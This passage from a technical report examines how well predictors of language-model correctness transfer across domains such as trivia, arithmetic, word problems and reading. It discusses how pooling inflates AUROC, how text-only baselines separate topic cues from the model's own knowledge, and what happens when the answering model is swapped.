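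Testing within domains also has a weakness, which is that the result depends on how the domains are defined. TriviaQA contains history, sport and film, so a predictor can beat an AUROC of 0.5 "within trivia" by giving history questions lower scores. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) sorted the subjects of MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice exam, into six domains and measured how well models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in each subject. Across models, two subjects from the same domain were no more alike in this respect than two from different domains. A within-domain AUROC therefore removes only the topic differences that the domain labels capture, and finding the rest takes other controls, such as a text-only baseline.

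### What happens when the mix changes

In the example of 100 trivia and 100 arithmetic questions, another predictor has some real information about individual questions. In each domain, it gives a high score to three quarters of the questions the model will get right and to one quarter of those it will get wrong. Its AUROC is 0.75 within trivia, within arithmetic and on any mixture of the two. A further predictor combines this signal with the base rates. It ranks every trivia question above every arithmetic question and uses the high or low score to order the questions within each domain.

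| Predictor | Within each domain | Pooled, 100 trivia and 100 arithmetic | Pooled, 180 trivia and 20 arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the domain only | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| High-or-low signal only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both combined | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the equal mix, the base-rate predictor beats the high-or-low signal, although it is worse within each domain. Their order reverses when nine in ten questions are trivia, even though the predictors and the difficulty of each question are unchanged.

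Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals among real methods. They reanalysed 11,019 finished answers by Stable LM 2 12B, an open model, on four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, TriviaQA and CoQA, which asks questions about short passages. They compared 35 uncertainty scores, which form 595 pairs. On the held-out half of the data, one method beat the other on all four tasks in 239 pairs. In 66 of those 239, the losing method did better on some mixture of the tasks.

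In one comparison, the probability of the generated answer beat a score called NLI degree by at least 0.014 in every task and by 0.080 on an equal mix of the tasks, but trailed it by 0.079 on a different mix. This reversal held under three rules for marking the answers. The researchers found 62 reversals on the first half of the data. Of these, 55 also appeared on the second half at the same mix, but only 13 did so under all three marking rules. The researchers also allowed extreme mixes, so the counts don't measure how often a realistic change in use would reverse a ranking.

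The reversals came mostly from a difference in scale between tasks. When the researchers replaced each score by its rank within its own task, all 66 reversals disappeared. But ranking also discards any information in the scores about which task is harder. In the table above, that information raises the combined predictor from 0.75 to 0.88.

Thresholds are even more sensitive to base rates than rankings are. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported content) in finished answers by four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. For each method, it took the threshold that worked best on one of three datasets and applied it to the other two. The datasets were TruthfulQA, Natural Questions (real search queries) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). The measure of success was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged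 answers that were hallucinations) and recall (the share of hallucinations that were flagged). The last column below is calculated from the hallucination rates alone and is not one of the paper's results.

| Target dataset | Hallucination rate | F1, threshold from TruthfulQA or Natural Questions | F1, threshold from ARC-Challenge | F1 from flagging every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 93% | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
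| Natural Questions | 74% | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.5% | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Thresholds seem to transfer well between TruthfulQA and Natural Questions and badly to ARC-Challenge. Cherif attributes this to class frequency, and the last column supports this explanation. On TruthfulQA and Natural Questions, flagging every answer would have done better. The table therefore contains almost no evidence about whether the detection methods transfer. The sample is also small, with 50 questions per dataset and only five hallucinations among the 200 answers to ARC-Challenge.

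### When ranking between domains is useful

A deployed system does face a mixture of domains, and recognising the hard ones is useful as long as the mixture stays the same. Suppose a stronger model can take over 100 of the 200 questions in the example. Using the base-rate predictor, the system would send it all the arithmetic questions, which include 80 of the 100 failures. Using the high-or-low signal, it would send the 100 low-scoring questions, which include 75. The predictor with the higher pooled AUROC is therefore the better one for this purpose.

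Real systems benefit in the same way from ranking questions by difficulty. Zhou and colleagues used the model's certainty over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many answers to sample for each question. Compared with always sampling 256 answers, this cut generated tokens by 82%, while majority-vote accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 78.4%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of tokens, choosing which tasks to use them on solved more tasks than stopping runs that looked likely to fail. Early stopping began to help only at a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, and early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. Bulut also accepts that a difficulty signal is useful for routing. All three cases rely on differences between individual questions or tasks, which are finer than differences between domains.

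The benefit of knowing only the domain can disappear when the mixture shifts. With 180 trivia and 20 arithmetic questions, the model makes 52 errors. If the stronger model can take 76 questions, routing by base rate sends it all 20 arithmetic questions and 56 random trivia questions, which catches about 27 errors. Routing by the high-or-low signal catches 39. The base-rate predictor doesn't help when a user asks only trivia questions. Base rates can also change while the mixture stays the same, for instance when a developer replaces the answering model.

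Even with a stable mixture, a good between-domain ranking is weak evidence for a trained predictor. If the domain of each question is known, a short list of base rates gives the same ranking without access to hidden states.

### What to report

A separate AUROC for each domain is the most informative result, because an overall figure can hide large differences between domains. Cacioli asked 33 models to answer 1,500 MMLU questions and state their confidence in each answer. This differs from predicting correctness from the question alone, but the scoring problem is the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, 0.889 on applied and professional subjects, and 0.485 on natural science, which is no better than chance.

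Measuring such profiles reliably takes many questions. When Cacioli split the questions randomly into halves, the median correlation between a model's six-domain profiles on the two halves was only 0.16. The average profile over all 33 models was more stable, with confidence working best on applied and professional subjects and worst on formal reasoning and natural science. Difficulty doesn't explain this in any simple way, since the applied subjects also had the lowest accuracy.

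The main obstacle is that good models make few errors. With R right answers and W wrong ones, the AUROC of a useless predictor varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((R + W + 1) / (12 R W)).

For 250 questions with 20 errors, the median number in the atlas, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.07. With three errors it is 0.17, so an AUROC of 0.7 could easily be luck. Each per-domain AUROC should therefore come with a confidence interval and the numbers of right and wrong answers, which also give the base rate.

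Averaging the per-domain figures gives a summary that doesn't depend on the between term. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) uses the plain average over four sets of audio and visual questions as its main result and reports the pooled figure in an appendix. As Movahhedrad and colleagues point out, the average suits a system that only ranks questions within one task, while the pooled figure suits one that ranks across tasks. A plain average also gives a noisy domain as much weight as a well-measured one. In Cherif's data, asking the model to rate its own answer had the best pooled AUROC, but comparing several sampled answers had the best average. An AUROC of 0.93 on ARC-Challenge, computed from only five hallucinations, raised that average considerably.

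Calibration also needs checking in each domain. A predictor that always returns 0.5 is perfectly calibrated over all 200 questions in the example, but it is 30 points too low on trivia and 30 points too high on arithmetic. Each domain's Brier score should be reported next to p(1 − p), the score from always returning that domain's base rate p.

Any report of a pooled AUROC should include the mix of domains and the AUROC of a topic-only baseline on the same questions. For each question, the baseline returns the model's base rate in that domain, counted on a separate set of questions, so it needs no other training. On the equal mix in the example, a pooled AUROC of 0.88 is only 0.08 above the baseline's 0.80, though it looks excellent alone.

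## Moving a trivia-trained predictor to reading, arithmetic and code

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large test of transfer. They trained a predictor on TriviaQA alone and tested it on four tasks absent from its training data. The answering model was an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the whole network, so the results are only indirect evidence about the original model's hidden states.

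### Four unfamiliar tasks

The reading task was LAMBADA, in which the model supplies a missing word in a story passage. The arithmetic problems came from a program written for the study, which generates 19 kinds of bare calculation, from "What is 4 plus 9?" to three-digit problems that combine multiplication and subtraction. The code task used 8,000 Python functions from GitHub. The model saw the beginning of a file, ending with a function's name and a description of its purpose, and had to write a body that passed the project's own tests. The last task was GSM8K, where the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a number.

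For the scores below, a question counts as known if more than half of the model's 30 answers were right.

| Test task | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | 0.864 | 0.151 |
| Mixed arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.431 |

The predictor ranked arithmetic problems better than the trivia it had trained on. Its ranking was above chance but weak on LAMBADA, Python code and GSM8K. Similarity to trivia doesn't explain the order, since LAMBADA asks for a single English word and the predictor still did worse on it than on Python. Better ranking was possible on all three, since a predictor that also trained on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.99 on those tasks, and 0.75 on GSM8K, which it had not trained on.

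The table's two metrics, AUROC and Brier score, also rank the tasks differently. Arithmetic has the best AUROC, but its Brier score is worse than the one for Python functions, which have a much lower AUROC.

### Good rankings with bad probabilities

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gets 57 of 60 easy sums right, but only 4 of 40 hard multiplications. A predictor gives every easy sum a probability of 0.5 and every hard multiplication 0.1. Its AUROC is 0.93 and its Brier score is 0.19, both close to the real figures for arithmetic. The predictor ranks the problems almost as well as possible, but its probability for easy sums is 45 percentage points too low. Raising that probability to 0.95 would leave the AUROC at 0.93 and reduce the Brier score to 0.06.

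Kadavath and colleagues found that their trivia-trained predictor was mostly underconfident on new tasks, as in this example. Trivia labels can teach a predictor that a certain internal state goes with a 50% chance of recalling a fact, but not how often the same state goes with a correct sum. A modest number of marked arithmetic answers would be enough to rescale the predictor's scores, which already rank the questions in the right order.

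The predictor did worse on LAMBADA, where it gave nearly all the passages low scores. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have had by always returning 0.5. If every passage had scored exactly 0.2, a Brier score of 0.431 would mean that the model knew the answer to about 65% of them. A system that looked things up whenever the score fell below 0.5 would have done so for almost every passage, including the many the model could complete unaided. Raising all the scores by the same amount would remove most of the calibration error, but the AUROC would still be 0.606.

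The scores are probably low because a LAMBADA passage has little in common with a question about a known fact. In one of the paper's examples, a relay operator phones a man called Alan on behalf of a deaf woman called Gloria. The passage breaks off as she introduces herself, and the missing word is "Gloria". The model can copy the name from a few lines earlier without knowing anything about either person. But a predictor that had learned to detect whether the model recognises the people and places in a question would predict failure, because the model recognises neither Alan nor Gloria.

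The GSM8K Brier score of 0.200 overstates how well the predictor works because the model failed on most of these problems, and Kadavath and colleagues call the score somewhat misleading.

### Larger models transferred better, with a caveat

Repeating the experiment with models of 800 million, 3 billion and 12 billion parameters showed that the trivia-trained predictor's AUROC on LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python generally rose with model size. Calibration also tended to improve, although on LAMBADA it was very poor even for the largest model. Only the 52-billion-parameter model was tested on GSM8K, because the problems were too hard for the smaller models.

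Kadavath and colleagues take the trend as a sign that larger predictors generalise better. But each predictor forecasts the success of a model of its own size, so the predictor and its target change together. Their smaller models got almost every arithmetic question wrong, so the predictors had to pick out a few scattered successes. A larger model reliably gets the easy kinds of question right and the hard kinds wrong, which is a simpler pattern to predict. Separating the effect of the predictor's size from that of its target would require predictors of different sizes that all forecast the same model's success.

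### Adding an article or a hint

For the rodeo question at the start of this report, adding an article on Idaho's hall of fame that contained the answer raised the predictor's score from 18% to 78%. If the predictor had learned only which topics give the model trouble, its score should have changed little, because the topic was the same with or without the article.

Kadavath and colleagues then repeated the comparison across TriviaQA, which comes with a relevant Wikipedia article for each question. They cut long articles to 7,000 tokens so the question would still fit in the prompt. The average score rose when the article was present, and rose more for short articles, where the answer is presumably easier to find. The predictor had trained only on questions without articles, so it had not learned from its labels that an article helps.

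This is some of the best evidence in the study that the predictor responds to more than the subject of the question, but the researchers did not report what happens with an irrelevant article. Scores might rise whenever the prompt labels a passage as background information, or whenever a passage repeats words from the question, even if the answer isn't there. The stronger effect of short articles counts against the first possibility, though not decisively. The comparison also uses average scores, so it can't show whether 78% was the right score for the rodeo question.

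The hint experiments on GSM8K are closer to a proper control. In one problem, the task is to find how many points a school class still needs for a trip, and the hint shows the calculation of each pupil's total and ends with the answer, 145. The researchers cut such hints off at various fractions of their length. The predictors' scores generally rose as more of the hint was included, and did so more consistently for the predictor trained on all four other tasks than for the one trained only on trivia.

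"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also compared three kinds of hint using the four-task predictor. Good hints led to the right answer, bad hints were solutions by the 52-billion-parameter model that ended in a wrong answer, and irrelevant hints belonged to other problems. Good hints produced higher scores than bad ones, although the bad ones partly misled the predictor, and irrelevant hints lowered the score. More text alone therefore doesn't raise this predictor's score. The trivia-only predictor was not tested this way, so it might still be responding to something as simple as the presence of a worked solution.

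Scores on LAMBADA stayed low even though Gloria's name is in the passage, just as Idaho is in the article. The trivia-trained predictor seems to use supporting text when the question is still a trivia question, but not when reading the text is the whole task.

### Six open models in 2025

Three years later, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran a similar test on open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used the correctness direction instead of a fine-tuned network, and used TriviaQA to choose the direction and its layer.

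Three of the new datasets come from public tables: 10,000 questions about which country a city is in, 16,000 about a notable person's year of birth, and 9,000 about which country won a particular Olympic event in a particular year. The new datasets also include 6,000 arithmetic problems, such as 531 times 955, and about 8,000 problems from GSM8K. The models saw three worked examples before each question. The AUROCs in the table are averages over five rounds, each holding out a different fifth of the data.

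| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
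| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

The direction transfers well to cities and arithmetic, somewhat less well to birth years, and hardly at all to GSM8K. On medals it varies from 0.586 to 0.770. The medal results may be weaker because the questions contain nothing obscure. The name of a small town or a minor actor suggests how likely the model is to know the answer, but a question about men's gymnastics in 1948 combines a familiar sport with a familiar year, and the model's ability to answer depends on whether it has stored that combination.

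The 2022 trend with model size is much less clear here. Llama 3.3 70B has the highest AUROC on trivia and medals, but the second lowest on birth years and arithmetic, and it is at chance on GSM8K. The table has only one model of that size, and the smaller ones come from several families, so there is too little evidence to confirm or refute the earlier trend. Llama 3.3 70B is also the only model whose stated confidence had a clearly higher AUROC than the direction on a new dataset, reaching 0.913 on arithmetic.

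Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report no Brier scores to compare with those from 2022, but a similar problem appeared when they turned the direction into a yes-or-no classifier by choosing a threshold on TriviaQA. For Ministral 8B on cities, the AUROC was 0.840 but the classifier's accuracy was 0.500. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.835 and the accuracy was 0.520, compared with an accuracy of 0.943 for a direction and threshold learned from arithmetic.

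The paper's accuracy measure probably gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. On GSM8K it is between 0.500 and 0.503 for every model, although the models solved between 11% and 44% of the problems. If so, an accuracy of 0.500 with an AUROC of 0.840 means that nearly all the cities questions fell on the same side of the threshold. The classifier still ranked the questions well, but anyone who wants decisions from it has to reset the threshold for each new kind of question. The trivia threshold transferred better for Mistral 7B on cities, where it gave an accuracy of 0.771, close to the 0.811 from training on cities.

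### Where the two studies agree

In both the 2022 and 2025 experiments, the predictors ranked bare arithmetic much better than word problems. AUROC for arithmetic was 0.93 in 2022 and 0.78 to 0.86 in 2025, compared with 0.62 and 0.50 to 0.60 for word problems. The experiments used different models, types of predictor and ways of making the labels, so a quirk of one method is unlikely to explain the gap.

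The higher figures from 2022 don't show that fine-tuning transfers better than a probe, because the answering models and the arithmetic problems also differed. The GSM8K figures are especially hard to compare. Kadavath and colleagues let the model write out its working, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used prompts that showed only a problem and a boxed number, with no steps in between. The two predictors were therefore forecasting success at different tasks. Transfer was poor in both cases, so the missing steps can't be the only reason for it.

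The results on reading (LAMBADA) and code (Python functions) come from one family of models from 2022. The 2025 study included neither task, so these results lack a second test.

### Why bare arithmetic transfers and word problems do not

The simplest explanation is that the difficulty of a bare calculation is visible in the question. For example, 423 times 740 is clearly harder than 4 plus 9. The invented predictor reached an AUROC of 0.93 only by separating an easy kind of problem from a hard kind, without distinguishing between problems of the same kind. A predictor could reach the published arithmetic figures in the same way, because those figures combine problems of different sizes with different operations.

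GSM8K has no such shortcut. In one of its problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total. A much harder problem can have equally small numbers and describe equally ordinary people and objects. The problems are also all of the same general kind, so a predictor has to make finer distinctions than on a mixture of one-digit sums and three-digit products. Part of the gap between the two AUROCs therefore comes from the test sets and would exist for almost any predictor.

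But visible number size can't fully explain the transfer, because training on TriviaQA doesn't teach a predictor that large products are hard. A text-only baseline that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on the same trivia reached only 0.34 to 0.53 on arithmetic, even though its input included the numbers. For the correctness direction to work, the model's hidden states must already place long multiplications closer to unanswerable trivia than to easy trivia.

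Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, tested the number-size explanation directly in a related setting. They fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, to state its confidence after answering addition and subtraction questions. For comparison, they gave a logistic regression only the number of digits, the operation, and the way the numbers were written in each question. They then tested both on other kinds of arithmetic.

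On multiplication and division, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.127 and the three-fact rule had 0.177. The rule did worse than a constant prediction carried over from the training questions, which scored 0.153. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 100, the stated confidence scored 0.290 and the rule 0.297. The paper's main results instead give the stated confidence 0.155 on multiplication and division and 0.220 on questions with many correct answers, which are still better than the rule's scores. Lin and colleagues conclude that simple cues such as the size of the numbers can't fully explain the stated confidence's performance.

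This conclusion is weaker than it may seem for predictors that use only the question. GPT-3 gave its confidence after its answer, so it could have used signs that the answer was wrong. The three-fact rule was also at a disadvantage because its training included no multiplication, so it couldn't learn that multiplying is harder than adding. GPT-3 had already been trained on text about both. And the training labels were the success rates of whole question types, so "10 × 10 = 100" would get a low label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. The experiment shows that a model can predict which kinds of arithmetic are hard better than a crude rule can, but not that it can predict which of two similar calculations it will get wrong.

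A stricter test would use problems with the same operation and number of digits, such as three-digit multiplications. If a trivia-trained predictor could still rank these by the model's chance of success, number size would not explain the transfer. If its AUROC fell to 0.5, its transfer to arithmetic would come only from detecting which problems look hard.

The predictor may also do poorly on word problems because it reads the wrong layer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide a partial check by also reporting how the trivia-trained direction performs at the best layer for each new dataset. On GSM8K, this raises the AUROC range from 0.50–0.60 to 0.55–0.68. The higher figures are optimistic because the layer was chosen using GSM8K answers. For Ministral 8B, the best of 36 layers was near the very bottom of the network, where the model has done little processing of the problem, so the direction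 may reflect a superficial feature such as length. The gains on arithmetic were larger. For Llama 3.3 70B, moving from layer 76 to layer 32 raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.979. Choosing a better layer helps on both word problems and arithmetic but doesn't close the gap between them.

Word problems seem to lack the kind of information that trivia teaches a predictor to use. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained question-only probes separately on factual questions and on mathematics, using three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, they reduced each question to its names and nouns. The probes kept a substantial part of their performance on the factual datasets, which suggests that they had relied heavily on how familiar the people, places and concepts were. On GSM1K, a set of about 1,000 grade-school word problems, the reduction removed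 the information the probes needed, because success there depended on how the quantities related to one another.

A predictor trained on trivia would have had good reason to learn whether names and nouns are familiar, but little reason to learn whether the model can do a calculation. In the GSM8K problem about Natalia selling clips to her friends, the names and nouns are familiar whether or not the model can add up the sales. On the competition problems in the MATH dataset, by contrast, Ashuach and colleagues found that names and nouns preserved much of the probes' performance, perhaps because they include technical terms that mark a problem as advanced. If familiarity is what transfers from trivia, a trivia-trained predictor should do better on MATH than on GSM8K, even though the MATH problems are harder. Neither of the two transfer studies included MATH.

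## Checking whether the predictor reads the topic or the model's knowledge

A trivia-trained predictor that responds to familiar names could be using information about the question or about what the model knows. Researchers have tried to separate the two with four controls: training predictors on the question's text alone, testing those text-only predictors on new datasets, replacing the model that reads the question with another one, and scoring only the questions on which two models disagree.

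### Subtracting a text-only baseline

Seo and colleagues measure how well a predictor can do without any access to the answering model. They pass each question through Sentence-BERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers that captures its general meaning. A small neural network then learns from these numbers whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. The encoder is too small to store many facts and has no connection to Llama, so they treat the resulting AUROC as the contribution of question-side information. They call it the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. Another network of the same design learns from Llama's own hidden states, and the subtraction gives

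model-side contribution ≈ AUROC from hidden states − AQE.

ParaRel is the best case to work through, because some of the paper's other tables are inconsistent with each other. The version used here has 25,133 questions in 31 domains, each covering one type of fact, such as a person's field of work. The training questions come from 15 domains. One test uses other questions from those 15, and a second uses questions from the remaining 16.

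| Test domains | Hidden states | Question text only (AQE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.8876 | 0.8261 | 0.0615 |
| New | 0.7034 | 0.5755 | 0.1279 |

An AUROC of 0.89 does not by itself show that the hidden-state predictor detects knowledge, because a baseline that uses only the text gets 84% of the way from chance to that figure on the same domains. On new domains, the text baseline is only slightly better than chance, and the hidden-state predictor loses about half of its advantage over chance. Llama 3 70B shows the same pattern, with the text baseline falling from 0.86 to 0.53 and the hidden-state predictor from 0.90 to 0.69.

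### Three cues in the questions

Seo and colleagues describe three main cues that let a text-only predictor do so well. One is incomplete answer lists. ParaRel accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, but he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" gets a "wrong" label. Because many people have worked in several fields, a predictor can learn to expect failure whenever a question asks about a field of work. Completing the answer lists would make this predictor less accurate without changing what the model knows.

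The domain is another cue. Llama's base rates in ParaRel's domains tend towards 0 or 1, so the high text-only AUROC is partly a pooling effect, like the one in the trivia and arithmetic example.

The third cue is the type of question. On Mintaka, a set of 20,000 questions on subjects such as films, sport and history, Llama 3 8B answers 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of those that ask for a number.

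Testing on new domains removes much of the benefit of knowing the domain, but the text baseline's AUROC of 0.58 is still above chance. Seo and colleagues interpret such remaining above-chance performance as a sign of cues they have not identified.

### Why the subtraction can mislead

The difference in the table rises from 0.06 to 0.13 on new domains. Seo and colleagues conclude from results like this that predictors rely more on model-side information when question-side cues are weak. On ParaRel, however, only the test questions seem to change between the two rows. If so, both rows use the same predictor, and it can't have learned to rely on different information.

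The larger difference could instead come from the way AUROC behaves. AUROCs do not add up, because a signal that would help a lot on its own adds little to a predictor that already ranks most pairs correctly. To see how much this matters, suppose that the text provides one signal about success and the model's memory provides another. Suppose also that the signals are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. The best combination of the two then satisfies

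z² = z_text² + z_model²,

where z = Φ⁻¹(AUROC), the point on a standard normal curve that has a share of the distribution equal to the AUROC below it.

On the same domains, z is 1.214 for the hidden states and 0.939 for the text. This leaves √(1.214² − 0.939²) = 0.769 for the memory signal, or an AUROC of 0.78. On new domains, z is 0.534 for the hidden states and 0.190 for the text, which leaves 0.499, or an AUROC of 0.69. By this calculation the memory signal is weaker on new domains, although subtracting the text AUROC from the hidden-state AUROC makes it look twice as strong there.

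The values 0.78 and 0.69 are only illustrations, because real signals are unlikely to be independent and a network trained on old domains won't combine them optimally on new ones. They show that the size of the difference can't be compared between tests with different text baselines. The rows also use different questions. A positive difference is still evidence that the hidden states contain useful information missing from the encoder's summary of the text.

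### Confidence in a one-word answer

Seo and colleagues also propose a predictor input that should contain less information about the topic. They add "You must answer in only one word" to the prompt and average the probabilities of the model's most likely first tokens, choosing the number of tokens on the training questions. The method needs no generated text, so it still makes its prediction before the model answers.

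The one-word instruction matters because a model can assign high probability to the first token of a response even when it can't answer the question. When asked to explain *Breaking Dawn*, Llama 3 8B normally starts by repeating the title. With the instruction, its most likely first token is "Tw", the beginning of "Twilight", the book's series. The probability of that token depends more on whether the model has stored something about the book.

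The table gives the AUROCs on ParaRel for both sizes of Llama 3.

| Input | 8B, same domains | 8B, new domains | 70B, same domains | 70B, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, normal prompt | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.709 | 0.599 |
| Confidence, one-word prompt | 0.692 | 0.731 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Hidden states | 0.888 | 0.703 | 0.899 | 0.687 |
| Hidden states and one-word confidence | 0.890 | 0.761 | 0.898 | 0.708 |

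One-word confidence performs much worse than the hidden states on familiar domains but better on new ones. Seo and colleagues suggest that a single number holds too little information about the topic for a predictor to learn which domains to score lower. This fits the earlier comparison of probe designs, in which performance on a new format dropped less with some compact inputs than with raw hidden states. Adding the hidden states to the one-word confidence raises the AUROC on new domains for the 8B model but lowers it for the 70B model.

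A single confidence score can still depend on the question. On a yes-or-no question, only two first words are plausible, so the model's confidence will tend to be high even if it is guessing. The subtraction can't check for this, because Seo and colleagues designed it for hidden states and don't apply it to confidence scores. The best evidence that one-word confidence reflects something other than topic is its performance on domains not used in training.

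### A stronger text baseline on new datasets

A small encoder may also miss cues in the text. It might detect that a question is about someone's field of work but not that the person is obscure. The subtraction would then attribute to Llama's memory something that a well-read person could tell from the name.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a more capable encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which represents each question as 3,072 numbers. They trained a logistic regression on these numbers as a text baseline, using the same kind of TriviaQA labels as for the correctness direction, and tested both predictors on all six datasets. The table shows the direction's AUROC minus the text baseline's, so a negative number means the text baseline did better.

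| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.048 | +0.092 | +0.069 | +0.057 | +0.330 | −0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.067 | +0.125 | +0.208 | +0.202 | +0.386 | −0.074 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.049 | +0.077 | +0.134 | −0.036 | +0.437 | +0.017 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | −0.055 | +0.116 | +0.216 | +0.037 | +0.510 | −0.024 |
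| Mistral 7B | −0.050 | +0.087 | +0.170 | +0.007 | +0.289 | +0.020 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.055 | +0.057 | +0.158 | +0.044 | +0.390 | −0.020 |

On TriviaQA, the text baseline beats the hidden-state predictor for five of the six models. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues replaced the logistic regression with boosted decision trees, which can learn more complicated patterns, the baseline won for all six, by 0.03 to 0.11 AUROC. A hidden-state predictor's AUROC on held-out trivia is no evidence that it detects what the model knows, since a predictor that uses only the text of the questions can do better.

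The order reverses on most of the new datasets. The direction beats the text baseline for every model on birth years, cities and arithmetic, and for five of the six models on medals. On GSM8K, neither method is much better than chance. The text baseline often scores well below 0.5 on arithmetic, which somewhat exaggerates the direction's margins. Compared with chance, the direction's advantage on arithmetic is between 0.28 and 0.36.

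The boosted trees did best on trivia but transferred worse than the logistic regression to every factual dataset and to GSM8K. We would expect this result if the trees relied on topic cues.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a transferable signal about the model's own competence that is absent from the meaning of the question. One reason for caution is that the two predictors differ in their classifier as well as their input. The correctness direction is only a difference between two averages, so it may pick up fewer quirks of the training data than the regression on text embeddings, which has 3,072 weights. Computing the same difference of averages on the text embeddings would show how much of the gap is due to the classifier.

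Second, the answering model may simply represent the question better than the encoder does. A language model trained on a huge amount of text may represent Hungerford as a small English town and Charles Darwin as a major scientist. If most language models do this, the hidden states of any of them might transfer equally well, and the predictor would be using general knowledge about the question. Testing this requires swapping the answering model for another language model.

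### Swapping the models

Kadavath and colleagues tried such a swap in 2022 with two 12-billion-parameter models that had similar abilities but different pretraining data. They trained each model to predict its own success. On questions that only the first model got right, its predictor gave an average P(IK) of 0.463, while the second model's gave 0.408. On questions that only the second model got right, its predictor gave 0.477 and the first model's gave 0.409.

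Each predictor gives higher scores where its own model succeeds, so each has learned something specific to that model. A general tendency to give high scores would have raised one predictor's scores on both sets of questions. The gaps are small, though, and the predictors could have learned this from the labels alone. If the first model had been trained on more science, even a text-only predictor trained on its labels would learn to give science questions higher scores, and the questions that only this model got right would also include more science.

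Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each network on the other model's labels. When two networks learn from the same labels, any difference between them must come from the networks themselves. Predictors seemed to generalise better when the network and the labels came from the same model. This suggests that the predictors use some information from the model itself, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

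Later experiments with open models found almost no such advantage. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to predict from a question alone whether a particular model would answer it correctly. They trained on roughly 10,000 MMLU questions and tested on 3,500. Each row of the table compares how well a model's success could be predicted from its own network and from another one.

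| Model whose success is predicted | AUROC, own network | AUROC, other network | Other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.732 | Llama 3 70B |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.753 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.730 | 0.737 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.703 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (another run) | 0.719 | 0.751 | Qwen 3 8B |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.756 | 0.714 | Qwen 2.5 7B |

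A network may score highest in a row because it is a better predictor in general. For instance, Qwen 3 8B predicts both itself and Qwen 2.5 7B better than Qwen 2.5 7B does. Averaging over the two members of each pair removes this effect and leaves an advantage of 0.005 to 0.013 for networks predicting themselves. The two runs in which Qwen 2.5 7B predicts itself differ by 0.011, so an advantage of this size could easily be noise.

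Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy rather than AUROC. Llama 3 70B predicts its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen 2.5 72B predicts Llama's success with 78.2%. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well. These accuracies are therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge, and the AUROCs are better evidence for the paper's conclusion.

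Using MMLU may also hide some model-side information. Its 57 subjects give a predictor many topic cues, which any capable network learns when fine-tuned on thousands of labelled questions. The questions are also multiple-choice, so a model can get some right by elimination or luck.

If a model's success depends mostly on the question, other models' records of right and wrong answers should help predict it. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training one Qwen 3 8B network on the records of eight models, with the model's name in each prompt. Using only the question, this network was about 2 percentage points more accurate than networks each trained on a single model's record. In a version also given the answer letter the model had chosen, removing the model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

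### Questions on which models disagree

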